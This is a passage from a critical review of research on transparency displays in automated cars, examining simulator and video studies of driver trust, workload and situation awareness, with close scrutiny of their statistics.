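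Other work on unmanned vehicles supports the narrower claim about decisions. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants agreed or disagreed with an agent's advice about missions. Greater transparency made them faster and more accurate, and reduced their workload. Whenever their trust was inappropriate, some participants also received feedback telling them to check the display carefully, but this did not make them more accurate. Showing people information about a particular recommendation seems more useful than telling them to be careful.

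Giving the reasons for a recommendation often helps people judge it, provided the reasons are easy to interpret. Adding projections and uncertainty information sometimes helps further, but sometimes has no effect or hinders them, so the evidence does not show that more transparency consistently helps.

### From the control station to the car

The Army designed these displays for trained operators whose job is to watch a screen. Even the students in Boyce's experiment had about 45 minutes of training. Many drivers will get less, and because they will be watching the road or reading a book, they will not be able to give the display the same attention.

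Drivers also have less time, and may have only six or seven seconds to understand a situation and act. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide whether to accept advice about unmanned vehicles. With 12 seconds, they made less accurate decisions and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not cancel out the effect of time pressure.

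A planning agent waits for an answer, whereas an automated car keeps moving unless somebody intervenes. Mercado's agent was also wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had good reason to check every plan. A driver whose car makes a mistake once in thousands of kilometres has very little reason to check, and may not be looking at the display when it happens.

The most serious difference may be that the information a car displays can itself be wrong. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommended plan was wrong, so participants could safely compare it with what they knew from other sources. If a car misidentifies a stopped truck as an overhead sign, its display may give the driver a clear and convincing but false reason to leave the car in control.

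## Does the driver need the reasons? Three displays in a simulated Level 4 car

In *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance*, Li and colleagues varied how much a simulated car's screen revealed about its manoeuvre around a stopped truck. The car recognised the truck on every drive and could steer around it without help. One group of drivers saw only the car's action (transparency level 1), another saw the action and a projection of the event (levels 1 and 3), and a third saw the action, the reason and the projection. If people do as well without the reason as with it, a designer could leave it out when time is short.

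### Two drives past a truck

The analysis covers 36 licensed drivers aged 23 to 44, about 12 for each display. They sat in front of three monitors, and a laptop to their right served as the car's centre screen. In a five-minute practice session, the researchers told them that the car was very reliable but that they could press a button to take over if they felt unsafe.

Each drive began with about 65 seconds of a non-driving task. The laptop showed a new digit every 1.1 seconds, and participants had to press a key whenever a digit matched the one before it. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and exposed the truck. The laptop beeped and replaced the digits with an animated bird's-eye view of the car and the traffic around it. Once the car had passed the truck, the digits came back and continued until the car parked.

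Everyone made the trip twice, once with the truck 130 metres away when it came into view and once with it 260 metres away. A speed of 78 km/h is 78,000 metres in 3,600 seconds, or about 21.7 metres per second. The time available was therefore

130 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 6 seconds, or 260 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 12 seconds.

Li and colleagues took these time budgets from research on takeover requests, which suggested that 6 seconds is acceptable for a driver busy with another task and that 12 is fairly generous. A participant who wanted to stop behind the truck had less time than that, because a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 34 metres to stop from 78 km/h. The driver would have to start braking within about 4.5 seconds in the urgent version and 10.5 seconds in the other.

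However, Chen and colleagues were writing about operators with an urgent decision to make when they suggested that reasons can be given later. In this simulation, drivers never needed to brake or otherwise intervene.

### More trust, and a little less attention to the road

The table gives the main results for each display. The takeover totals add up the two versions of the drive.

| Measure | Action only | Action and projection | Action, reason and projection |
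|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, mean rank among 72 scores | 18.71 | 45.21 | 45.58 |
| Digit-task accuracy, mean rank among 144 scores | 58.63 | 80.25 | 78.63 |
| Workload, mean score | 84.12 | 78.22 | 100.64 |
| Unprompted takeovers in 24 drives | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Researchers calculate mean ranks by ordering all the scores from lowest to highest, numbering them and averaging the numbers within each group. If the display made no difference to trust, each group would average about 36.5. The action-only group was far below that, and the other two groups were well above it and almost level with each other. The overall difference was statistically significant. Ranks show only the order of the scores, so the gap between the groups on the seven-point questionnaire could be large or modest.

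Participants were also significantly more accurate on the digit task with either of the richer displays. But accuracy was about 96% overall, which left little room for a display to improve it. At one digit every 1.1 seconds, a 65-second stretch would contain about 59 digits, so a typical participant made two or three mistakes in each stretch.

Participants spent about 80% of their time looking at the laptop. The groups with the richer displays looked at it significantly more, and at the road significantly less, than the action-only group. The laptop was showing digits in the stretches before and after the truck, so this result reflects how willing people were to ignore the road rather than how interesting they found the transparency display. Li and colleagues count that willingness as a sign of trust.

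There were eight takeovers in 72 drives. Three were in the action-only group's urgent drives, and each of the other five combinations of display and distance had one. The differences were not significant, but with so few takeovers a significant result was very unlikely. Li and colleagues had also dropped two recruits from the analysis because of technical problems and "consistent manual driving". Driving manually throughout is a clear sign that someone won't rely on the automation, so leaving out even one such person could matter in a comparison based on eight takeovers.

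Urgency had no significant effect on any measure, and some participants said in interviews that the two drives felt much the same. The experiment therefore did little to test the idea behind it, that projections are especially useful when time is short. Urgency did matter in *Investigating impact of situation awareness-based displays of semi-autonomous driving in urgent situations*, for which participants watched simulated videos at three degrees of urgency. Those researchers also measured situation awareness. Li and colleagues oddly did not, even though they were testing a model built on it, so their experiment can't show whether people with the fuller displays understood the manoeuvre any better.

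### The case for leaving the reasons out

Li and colleagues favour the display with the action and the projection. Participants trusted it about as much as the display with all three levels, and their average workload was lowest with it. One participant who saw all three levels said the screen looked a little messy and preferred to judge the danger by watching the road. Li and colleagues conclude that too much information may do harm in a risky task with little time.

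Only workload differed much between the two richer displays, and the difference across all three groups was not significant (p = 0.074). Participants rated time pressure, mental load and stress, each on a 100-point scale. One group's mean was 100.64, which is higher than an average of three such ratings can be, so the weighting must have stretched the scale. The scores can be compared with one another but not with workload scores from other studies.

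The groups were also small, with 12 people in each. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which for workload is nearly 50 points. The two richer displays differed by 22 points. A real difference of 22 points would matter to a designer, but this experiment would usually miss it. For trust, the nearly identical mean ranks of these two displays are some evidence that reasons added little, but the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

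A simpler problem, which more participants would not solve, is that no group saw the action and the reason without the projection. Trust rose when Li and colleagues added a projection to the action, but it might have risen just as much if they had added a reason instead. Perhaps people dislike a sparse screen and are happy with anything that fills it. The results suggest that drivers can do without the reason if they have the projection, but they don't show that projections are worth more than reasons.

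The group's previous study included the missing display. According to Li and colleagues, *Effects of Automation Transparency on Trust* (2023) examined fully autonomous driving with displays that showed the action alone, the action and reason, or all three levels. They cite it among the studies in which trust or performance rose with each increase in transparency, and say that showing the automation's reasoning raised trust. That design can test the effect of adding reasons to an action, but not the effect of replacing those reasons with a projection.

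Together, the two studies cover all four displays, but they used different driving scenarios and different participants, so comparing their results can't reliably show which single addition increases trust the most. Answering that would require testing all four displays in one experiment.

Li and colleagues attribute the near tie to the simplicity of the event. The truck was in plain view through the windscreen, and several participants with the richer displays said they had ignored the screen and watched the road. Another said he had looked back at the screen too late to take it in. If many participants did this, the experiment is weak evidence about whether drivers need the reasons, because few of them would have read the reasons. A hazard that the driver can't see would be a fairer test.

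### Thirty-six people and 144 scores

The published statistics suggest that Li and colleagues treated repeated scores from the same person as if they came from different people. The three mean ranks for trust average 36.5, the midpoint of 1 to 72, so the test used 72 scores, two from each of the 36 participants. The mean ranks for the digit task average 72.5, the midpoint of 1 to 144, so that test used four scores per person. The gaze test has 124 degrees of freedom. Adding the 12 combinations of display, distance and stage gives 136 records, four from each of the 34 people with usable eye-tracking data.

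A second score from the same person adds some evidence, but less than a score from another person would, because someone who is relaxed about automation will probably rate the car highly both times. A test that ignores this overstates the evidence. The published test for trust seems to have done so, since the standard formula with 24 independent scores in each group gives a test statistic of 26.0, very close to the published 26.1.

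A rough upper limit on the effect of this problem comes from assuming that each person gave exactly the same score every time. The experiment would then contain only 36 independent trust scores. The test statistic would fall to about 12.8, for a p-value of about 0.002, so the difference in trust would still be significant. Under the same assumption, the p-values for digit-task accuracy and gaze would both rise above 0.2. The real values are probably lower, because people are never perfectly consistent, but neither result is secure. The workload result, which wasn't significant to begin with, would be even weaker.

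### A difference that may have been there from the start

Comparing gaze and accuracy before and after the display appeared on each drive raises another doubt. Li and colleagues predicted that reliance would increase once people had seen the display, but the share of time spent looking at the laptop rose only from 79.0% to 81.1%, and accuracy only from 95.6% to 95.9%. Neither change was significant.

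If the richer displays made people more willing to ignore the road, the gap between the groups should have widened after the display appeared. The gap in gaze did not widen significantly. The test Li and colleagues used for accuracy can't detect such a change.

Participants had already seen the display on the first drive, so its effect could have carried over to the second, which would explain the difference. But on the first drive they did the digit task for about a minute before the truck appeared, and the display couldn't have affected them before they had seen it in use. Comparing the groups during that minute would show whether the action-only group was already watching the road more, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. With 12 people in a group, two or three who habitually watch the road could produce much of the difference.

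The trust result is less open to this objection. Participants rated their trust after each drive, and the gap between groups is probably too large to be explained by chance differences in who was assigned to each.

### Trust in a car that makes mistakes

The best-supported finding is therefore that people trusted the car more when the screen showed more than the car's action. More trust is welcome for a passenger in a car that can cope. Li and colleagues also say that showing the action and projection together may improve trust calibration, but their experiment can't support that because the car never made a mistake.

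The crash that inspired the scenario involved a car with driver assistance systems, which hit a stationary fire truck, according to the accident report that Li and colleagues cite. Taking over would have been the right thing to do in that car, but in the simulator it counted as an undesirable result of mistrust.

*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did test a car that made errors. It has the same lead author as the truck experiment's paper but was submitted earlier, in May 2023. Thirty people each made 16 drives in fog to a junction where a pedestrian might be waiting to cross. A screen showed what the car had detected and suggested either braking or going straight on. Participants had 7 seconds to choose. The car was right on every drive for one group, on 75% of drives for another and on 50% for the third.

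Participants in the three groups, ordered from the most to the least reliable car, followed its suggestions 100%, 76% and 52% of the time, almost exactly as often as the suggestions were right. In the two groups whose car made errors, participants accepted nearly all of the correct suggestions and only about 6% to 8% of the wrong ones, as estimated from how often they followed the car and how often they chose correctly. Average trust also fell with reliability, from 4.05 out of 5 to 3.40 and 3.09.

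That is good calibration, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers described the car's reliability before every drive, and participants could check the junction for themselves. All three groups had the same type of display, so the experiment can't show whether reasons or projections helped. Its design could easily be combined with the displays from the truck experiment, which would test the SAT model much better than another experiment with a faultless car.

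The 2025 experiment also gives a reason to be wary of counting inattention as success. People whose car was always right rated their situation awareness lowest, at 2.74 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those whose car was right half the time. Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire, which includes items on how complex and changeable the situation was. But one participant whose car was always right said she had practically stopped watching the road towards the end and did what the screen suggested.

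### Later displays, and drivers who still had to intervene

Newer experiments show that a display can improve people's opinion of a car without much change in what they do, but they have not settled whether drivers need reasons. *From Black Box to Transparency* (2025) describes a simulator study in which 29 people rode with no display, with a basic one, and with a rich one that included the planned path and sensor views. About 38% braked at least once with no display or the basic one, and 28% with the rich one. As with the eight takeovers in the truck experiment, the difference favoured the fuller display but was not significant. The paper is inconsistent about which display people found most useful, so those ratings are hard to use.

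*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a study of 64 drivers at automation level 3. Drivers with an explanatory display did not take over significantly faster than those with a basic one.

The most worrying result comes from the level 2 study in *From Awareness to Intent*, published in April 2026. It exposed 48 drivers, without warning, to six hazards that the car failed to handle. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, and others saw both or neither. During a failure, the hazard could have no box around it, or the planned path could run straight into it.

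Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where the average was 46. Drivers who saw both the path and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher. Drivers gave these ratings straight after events in which the car had been wrong. The boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they were the only display that significantly improved drivers' ratings of their own awareness. Those ratings were lower when the display showed the path as well.

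Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the events, with no significant difference between displays. Each display had only 12 drivers, as in the truck experiment, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect on takeovers. Still, a planned path is mostly transparency level 1 information, which Li and colleagues gave to everyone. In their car, which made no mistakes, it could only reassure people who had no reason to worry, whereas with Level 2 automation it reassured people who had good reason to.

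## Eight combinations of detected objects, predictions and planned path

Nobody in the truck experiment saw the car's action and the reason for it without also seeing a projection. In an online study published in June 2022, Colley and colleagues tested something close to that missing display. They showed 216 people a video of a drive through a busy city centre, with graphics overlaid as if on the windshield. One overlay showed the objects the car had detected, another its predictions about other road users, and a third its planned path. Each overlay could be shown or hidden, which gave eight versions of the video, and each person saw only one.

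Participants watched videos and imagined being passengers. They could not brake or take over, and the researchers recorded only their opinions. The overlays follow the stages of a car's software rather than the SAT model, but the study is still relevant to the model because it separates kinds of information that most experiments add in a fixed order. The planned path shows an intended action, and a highlighted pedestrian beside it can show the reason for that action.

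### One drive, three overlays

The participants lived in the United States and were 26 years old on average. About three-quarters were women. The researchers asked them to imagine sitting in a car that steered, braked and accelerated by itself. In the video, people walked beside the road and crossed in front of the car, and near the end a parked vehicle pulled out.

For the detection overlay, a neural network coloured the pixels that belonged to pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs. Colley and colleagues left its mistakes in, so the colour flickered or disappeared when the network lost an object. Viewers could therefore see the network's uncertainty without a separate symbol. The idea comes from Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), who objected in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* that a general gauge of uncertainty doesn't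 show what the uncertainty is about. A missing colour shows this only if the viewer notices it.

The prediction overlay showed circles above pedestrians and arrows for other vehicles. A second neural network set the colour of each circle, which was yellow when it was unclear whether the person would cross. The 15 participants in a virtual-reality study, *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition* (2020), had especially liked a version with a third state for such uncertainty. No available software could predict vehicle paths from video alone, so the researchers drew the blue-to-pink arrows by hand, using each vehicle's speed and previous path.

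The researchers also drew the car's planned path by hand, with the same arrows and colours. The detection colours and pedestrian circles therefore showed real software errors, while the planned path showed only the uncertainty the researchers chose to draw.

### What the predictions cost

The table compares everyone who saw an overlay with everyone who didn't, roughly 108 people in each group. The last column shows each difference divided by the typical spread of the scores, which makes the different scales comparable.

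| Rating | Scale | Overlay | Hidden | Shown | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1–20 | Predictions | 9.89 | 12.40 | +0.5 |
| Too many graphics | 1–7 | Predictions | 2.53 | 4.16 | +0.9 |
| Unnecessarily complex | 1–5 | Predictions | 1.90 | 2.89 | +0.8 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians perfectly | 1–7 | Predictions | 5.65 | 4.51 | −0.7 |
| Trust | 1–5 | Planned path | 3.54 | 3.11 | −0.4 |

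The largest effect is on visual clutter, which the researchers measured by asking whether there were too many graphics. Ratings depended much more on whether predictions were shown than on the number of overlays. The four versions with predictions averaged between 3.75 and 4.63, and the four without them between 2.10 and 2.79. People who saw both the detected objects and the planned path therefore rated the view at most 0.7 points more cluttered than people who saw no graphics.

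That overlay put a circle above each person and arrows in front of the vehicles on a crowded street. Either the circles or the arrows could have been the main problem, but they always appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects.

An average of 4.16 is close to the middle of the scale, so people who saw the predictions were roughly neutral about whether there was too much on the windshield. Colley and colleagues suggest that the predictions increased workload by making people guess what each pedestrian would do and then compare their guess with the car's. This takes effort even on an uncluttered display, so clutter may not explain the extra workload. The effort might be useful for a driver supervising level 2 automation, but a passenger gains little from it.

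The predictions also lowered people's opinion of abilities unrelated to the overlay. Participants who saw the predictions rated the car's steering at 5.64 out of 7, against 5.99 for the others, although everyone watched the same drive. They were also more inclined to think they would have driven better than the car. Colley and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects judgments of other qualities.

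Participants in all eight groups nonetheless agreed, on average, that they would have welcomed more information about the car's predictions. But those who had seen the predictions found the graphics less reasonable (5.40 out of 7) than those who hadn't (5.95). A designer who only asked people what they want to see could therefore end up with a display they like less.

Some of the smaller effects are probably due to chance. The study had about 30 outcomes, and the three overlays can have seven effects on each, counting interactions. That makes about 210 tests, of which about 10 would look significant by chance. The results for clutter, complexity and pedestrian recognition are too strong to be due to chance. The workload and trust results (both p = 0.001) probably aren't either, but the steering result (p = 0.03) could be.

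### A planned path with nothing to explain it

Adding the planned path made people more sure that they knew the reasons for the car's behaviour when the detected objects were also shown, but less sure when the objects were hidden. SART ratings of how well people understood the situation followed a similar pattern. Showing the detected objects raised these ratings when the path was also shown, but made no difference without it.

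This makes sense, because people may wonder why an arrow changed if they see no reason for it, and a red pedestrian next to it can show them the reason. It also fits the SAT model's distinction between an action and the reason for it. But the p-values are 0.023 and 0.046 among about 210 tests, so the pattern is little more than a good hypothesis for another experiment.

People who saw predictions reported having more attention to spare when the detected objects were hidden, but less when the objects were visible. The pattern for perceived safety was even less clear. Adding the detected objects to predictions made people feel less safe when the planned path was hidden and safer when it was shown. People felt safest with no graphics or with the detected objects alone.

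Overall SART scores did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.51). By contrast, Colley and colleagues reported in 2021 that colouring both road users and signs on the windshield raised the average SART score from 16.25 to 19.56 in a simulated city. Each of the 32 participants in that experiment watched every version, which makes differences easier to notice, whereas each participant in the 2022 study saw only one.

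Colley and colleagues also compare their trust ratings of around 3 with an average of 5.33 in the virtual-reality study of pedestrian symbols, and suggest that the medium may matter. That is possible, but this comparison isn't evidence for it, because they measured trust on a five-point scale, on which 5.33 is impossible.

### Corrected overtrust or distracting graphics?

Almost none of the versions with graphics scored significantly better than the plain video on any measure. Colley and colleagues say this could be because people's trust already suited the car's abilities, or because people relied on the car without understanding how it worked. They think the first explanation is unlikely, because participants reported only a medium interest in automated vehicles, and conclude that people overtrusted the car. On this view, the overlays worked as intended by revealing the software's faults.

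The best evidence for this is the drop in participants' belief that the car recognises pedestrians. They rated whether it recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, and anyone who had watched the software make mistakes was right to be less confident of that.

The drop in trust is much harder to explain this way. Trust fell when the display included the planned path, which had no software errors because the researchers drew it by hand. The detection overlay did contain software errors, but it had no significant overall effect on trust.

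It is also unclear what level of trust would have been correct, because the study had no measure of reliability to compare with people's trust. The neural networks analysed the recording afterwards, so their mistakes had no effect on the driving. They worked from a single phone camera, whereas a real car might also use radar or laser sensors. But Colley and colleagues say their networks had as much time as they needed and may have outperformed the software in a car.

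Seeing a mistake can also upset passengers without improving their judgment. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator of a car at automation level 4 that explained its actions aloud. Anxiety rose when detailed explanations revealed that the car had misidentified an object. Vague explanations hid all the errors but did not make passengers feel safer. Such errors can be as harmless as mistaking a van for a bus, and noticing one tells passengers something true about the car without necessarily helping them judge how safely it drives.

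The other interpretation is that the graphics were poorly designed. Blue marked a vehicle in the detection overlay, a pedestrian's intention in the circles (in two shades) and a confident prediction in the arrows. Yellow meant either a sign or a pedestrian whose intention was unclear. Anyone who saw all three overlays had to distinguish these meanings while watching a crowded street. The introduction quoted in the paper describes the car's abilities but not the colour code.

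Flicker was probably another problem. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) later used similar detection colours and pedestrian symbols. Of the 25 participants who left comments, 9 complained about the colours or the flashing. One called the view "color-coded chaos", and another reported headaches. Everyone in that study saw the overlays, so it can't measure how much harm they did, but the complaints show that an accurate picture of a network's uncertainty can be unpleasant to watch.

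Both readings are probably partly right about the predictions, which revealed real errors and were also tiring to follow. For the planned path, the design is the more likely explanation. Any plan becomes less certain further ahead, but a passenger who sees the car's path turn pink might reasonably think the car doesn't know where it is going.

### Why recommend all three?

Colley and colleagues recommend combining all three overlays to show people how the car works, and letting users switch each one on or off. They acknowledge that the combinations caused clutter, but say that the clutter did not significantly raise workload or reduce trust, and that they could not identify significant negative effects of displaying more information. This conflicts with their own results, in which predictions raised both workload and clutter, and the planned path lowered trust. They also say earlier in the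 same discussion that predictions had a negative effect on workload.

The contradiction seems to come from using two kinds of test. The comparisons in the table have about 108 people on each side. Colley and colleagues also compared the eight versions in pairs, with about 27 people in each version, and found no significant difference in workload or trust between any two. Eight versions make 28 pairs, and under a strict correction for that many comparisons, each difference needs very strong evidence to count as significant.

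That result is weak evidence that the graphics did no harm. With such small groups and such a strict correction, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. For workload, that is more than 5 points, or twice the effect of the predictions. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that the number of versions and the strict correction could have hidden real effects.

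They also argue that clutter could help at first, because striking graphics attract a new user's attention and so help to build trust. The study can't test that, since each person watched one video once. Their suggestion that such videos could teach the public what the software can and can't do is more convincing, because someone watching at home can spare the extra effort.

For everyday use, a better starting point would be to show the detected objects and the planned path, with predictions available on request. A car could also limit its predictions to the people who matter most. One participant in Jansen and colleagues' study suggested highlighting every pedestrian the car had detected but adding a symbol only for those crossing. There is little evidence for either design yet, and passengers' opinions can't show whether either one would help a driver who has to take over.

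### A follow-up with the opposite result

In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) compared ways to draw an uncertain predicted path. In their first experiment, 280 people watched a simulated city drive. Twelve groups saw paths that differed in shape, whether the colour changed with uncertainty and whether the line faded out, and a thirteenth saw no paths. The researchers had already rejected varying line size because it quickly cluttered scenes with many vehicles.

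According to the paper's summary, colour conveyed uncertainty best, but no design clearly outperformed the others. Trust and workload did not differ significantly between the 13 groups. The team chose a plain line shaded from blue to red, partly because of earlier research and partly because people understood fading lines less well. Average workload was between 3 and 4 out of 20 in every group, compared with 10 to 12 in the 2022 study. The large gap between these two online video studies suggests that the scene may affect workload more than the graphics do.

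The second experiment used almost seven minutes of real road footage and 238 new participants. The car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles could each be shown or hidden. This time, software calculated both from recordings made by a car's cameras, radar and laser sensors.

People who saw the planned path trusted the car more (3.71 out of 5, against 3.41 for those who didn't) and found it slightly clearer what the car would do next (5.10 out of 7, against 4.90). People who saw the predicted paths rated the car's steering, braking and acceleration more highly. According to the summary, the predictions also improved perceived safety, but the detailed results show no significant difference. Neither overlay significantly affected workload.

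The contrast with 2022 is unlikely to be a matter of chance. The planned path lowered trust by 0.43 points in one study and raised it by 0.30 in the other. The gap of 0.73 is about four times its standard error, so something about the studies themselves probably made the difference. There are several candidates:

- The 2022 video showed a crowded city centre, while the later one showed a calmer town.
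- The later study had no circles above pedestrians and no coloured objects.
- Its researchers explained to participants what the colours meant.
- Its participants were about ten years older on average, and about half were men.

Even with the explanation, one participant in the later study said the colours on the planned path raised doubts about whether the car could cope.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) states that the 2022 study found higher trust when people could see the planned path. The original numbers show the reverse, and the description matches the 2023 result. The paper correctly reports that predictions raised workload in the 2022 study, and it mentions that clutter remains a problem when several graphics are active at once.

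The 2023 study reduced clutter partly by displaying only the most likely path for each vehicle, although its software calculated six possible paths over the next three seconds. This keeps the windshield readable but hides some of the uncertainty. For example, if the software calculated a 55% chance that an oncoming car would go straight and a 40% chance that it would turn across the road, the display would show only the straight path, even though the turn matters far more to anyone who might have to brake.

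Neither the lower trust in 2022 nor the higher trust in 2023 shows whether trust was calibrated. As Colley and colleagues point out, testing calibration requires measuring how capable the automation is and comparing cars of different capability. Their video method could do this, for example by showing the same overlays with software that misses one pedestrian in a hundred and software that misses one in ten. A good display should then produce clearly different levels of trust.

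## Augmented reality and staged displays for lane changes and nearby hazards

Colley and colleagues' 2022 study used the same kinds of overlay throughout the video. A car could instead reveal information in stages, for example by outlining a slow truck once it becomes a reason to change lanes, then drawing the new path just before the car moves over. Staging should reduce visual clutter, but it requires deciding what the driver needs at each moment. A French project addressed this problem for an augmented reality display, which draws graphics over the driver's view of the road, usually on the windshield.

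### Working out what to show during a lane change

Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues proposed a method for deciding what to display, how and when in *Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), using lane changes as their example. Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard had described the steps in detail in *Augmented Reality Interface Design for Autonomous Driving* (2015). Their car drives itself on motorways while the driver reads or writes, and later hands back control, so it is close to automation level 3.

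The method starts with Cognitive Work Analysis, which describes a job by the constraints on whoever does it. The team used the first two of its five phases. The first phase describes the lane change in five layers, from its purpose down to the hardware. The purpose is to move from one lane to another, and the criteria for judging the lane change are duration, risk and comfort. Meeting those criteria depends on functions such as monitoring nearby vehicles and measuring the gaps between them. Those functions depend on narrower processes, such as detecting another car's indicator, which in turn depend on equipment such as radar.

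The second phase follows the decision from trigger to action as a series of questions. The trigger might be a slow vehicle ahead. The next questions are factual and cover the other vehicles' speed and distance and whether any of them are signalling. These are followed by questions of interpretation, such as whether the gap is safe, and then by the options of overtaking or staying put. The final step is the procedure, from switching on the indicator to settling into the new lane.

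The answers to these questions form a long list of things a driver might need to know, because the analysis covers what anyone would need to change lanes, whether or not they are steering. The list includes lane width, fuel level, the automation's intentions and the time left before the driver has to resume control. A driver who is reading a book while the car drives itself doesn't need most of this information.

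The designers therefore rank the items next. They sort them by four functions that a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, as distinguished by the human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman in 2000. They derive rules from the resulting matrix about which items appear and which take priority, then specify the graphics and test them on drivers.

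Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow truck while another car comes up in the left lane. The display could cover the four functions as follows:

- **Acquiring information:** outlines around the truck and the other car.
- **Analysing it:** a mark showing that the gap on the left is too short.
- **Deciding:** a message that the car will overtake once the other car has passed.
- **Acting:** an arrow that appears as the car pulls out.

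In the SAT model, the first two mostly give reasons (transparency level 2), and the last two show what the car intends and what it is doing (transparency level 1). None of them specifically projects how the overtaking will turn out, but the French team wanted drivers to know about any manoeuvre that could interrupt the current one. Here, the car might have to drop back if the truck pulled out too.

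### Five interfaces and no clear winner

Pokam Meguia, Debernard and colleagues (2019), in *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, tested these ideas by comparing five augmented reality interfaces that differed in which of the four functions they covered. They measured situation awareness, discomfort and preference in 45 participants.

The first results did not agree on which interface was best for situation awareness. *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* reports that an interface with no transparency did not help people understand their surroundings, and that acquiring information and acting seemed to be the two necessary functions. Participants preferred the interface with the most transparency, but the experiment did not show that it made them more aware.

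If a display can include or leave out each of four functions, there are 16 possible interfaces. To separate the functions' effects by testing only five of these, researchers must assume that each function works the same way whatever else is on the display. That assumption seems doubtful, because an arrow into the left lane probably means more to a driver who can also see an outline around the truck.

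Still, it makes sense that those two functions would matter most, because a driver who can see what the car has detected and what it is doing can often guess the analysis and decision in between. Colley and colleagues' 2022 results for the planned path and detected objects hint at the same thing. Neither finding is strong, but both favour a fairly modest display. Such a display would help least when the car rejects a gap that looks big enough to the driver. It would outline both vehicles but wouldn't explain why the car stayed in its lane.

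### An explanatory windshield in clear weather and fog

Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll's *Catch My Drift* (2018) got much clearer results on situation awareness, partly because it compared a rich display with a very plain one. Thirty-two people rode as passengers in the driver's seat of a simulated car at automation level 4 or 5. Each took four city drives of about three minutes, two in clear weather and two in fog that cut visibility to about 50 metres. In each kind of weather, they had the explanatory windshield display on one drive and only speed, route and trip information on the other. The car had to manoeuvre suddenly when children ran into the road, parked cars pulled out or other drivers ignored red lights.

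Most of the explanatory display appeared only when relevant. As the car approached a junction, red arrows on the road showed where other traffic was coming from, and the number of arrowheads varied with its distance. A panel read "YIELD" or "DRIVE" to show what the car would do. The display outlined possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red. If the car had to brake hard, a bar across the road marked its predicted stopping point. In SAT terms, the panel showed an intended action, the outlines a reason, and the bar a projection.

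The display also removed information. When a threat was imminent, other elements temporarily disappeared so that the driver would look at the hazard.

Lindemann and colleagues measured awareness with a variant of SAGAT that paused the drive at chosen moments instead of random ones. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | Clear, basic | Clear, explanatory | Fog, basic | Fog, explanatory |
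|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness test, share of points | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Own rating of awareness, 1–19 | 10.69 | 13.75 | 8.28 | 13.38 |
| Trust, 1–7 | 4.62 | 5.53 | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| Stress, 1–7 | 4.16 | 3.22 | 4.59 | 3.19 |

The explanatory display significantly improved all four measures in both kinds of weather. Passengers who had the explanatory display in fog scored higher than passengers who had the basic display in clear weather.

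Some questions covered exactly what the display showed, such as the directions from which cars were entering a junction. Correct answers to these questions suggest that the display worked as intended, but the scores may not reflect awareness of parts of the scene that the designers left unmarked. The scoring was also lenient, because people gained points for identifying real threats and lost none for wrongly marking harmless objects.

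The improvement on the test was 26 percentage points in fog and 20 in clear weather. Lindemann and colleagues had predicted that the display would help more when visibility was poor, but the difference between the two improvements was not significant (p = 0.416). The experiment was too small to settle the question. Assuming that people's two changes in score were unrelated, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 15 points. Fog lowered people's own ratings by an average of 0.38 points with the explanatory display and 2.41 with the basic one, a significant difference.

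Fog also calls for caution because a simulator can mark every object precisely in any weather, while a real car's cameras, like its driver, detect less in fog. The display could therefore be least accurate when the driver depends on it most.

With the basic display, people who rated themselves as more aware tended to score higher on the awareness test (a correlation of 0.38). With the explanatory display there was no significant correlation, and in clear weather people who thought they had perceived more tended to score slightly lower. Test scores varied about as much with either display, so a narrower range of scores doesn't explain the change. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the explanatory display may lead people to overestimate their awareness, or that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

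They argue that feeling more aware is still worthwhile in a highly reliable car because it can make passengers more comfortable. That argument is reasonable for passengers but not for drivers supervising level 2 automation. The higher trust ratings have the same limitation because the simulated car handled every hazard.

Participants mostly liked the explanatory display, and 81% would choose it over conventional displays alone. But 22% felt it blocked their view to some extent, and participants disagreed about whether it distracted them from watching the surroundings themselves. The experiment tested all of the display's elements together, so it can't show which of them helped or whether it mattered that they appeared and disappeared.

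### A car drifting in from behind

A 2022 simulator experiment came closer to testing the timing. Sixteen drivers supervised a level 2 automated car travelling at about 30 km/h in the middle of three lanes. Another car approached fast from behind on the left, driving on the lane line. The researchers adapted a Tesla-style screen into three versions, each adding something to the one before.

In the first design, the icon for the other car turned red when the car appeared in the mirror and stayed red. In the second, the icon changed from red to yellow and then grey as the other car sped away. The third also showed a yellow block on the left of the screen as an early warning before the other car was visible.

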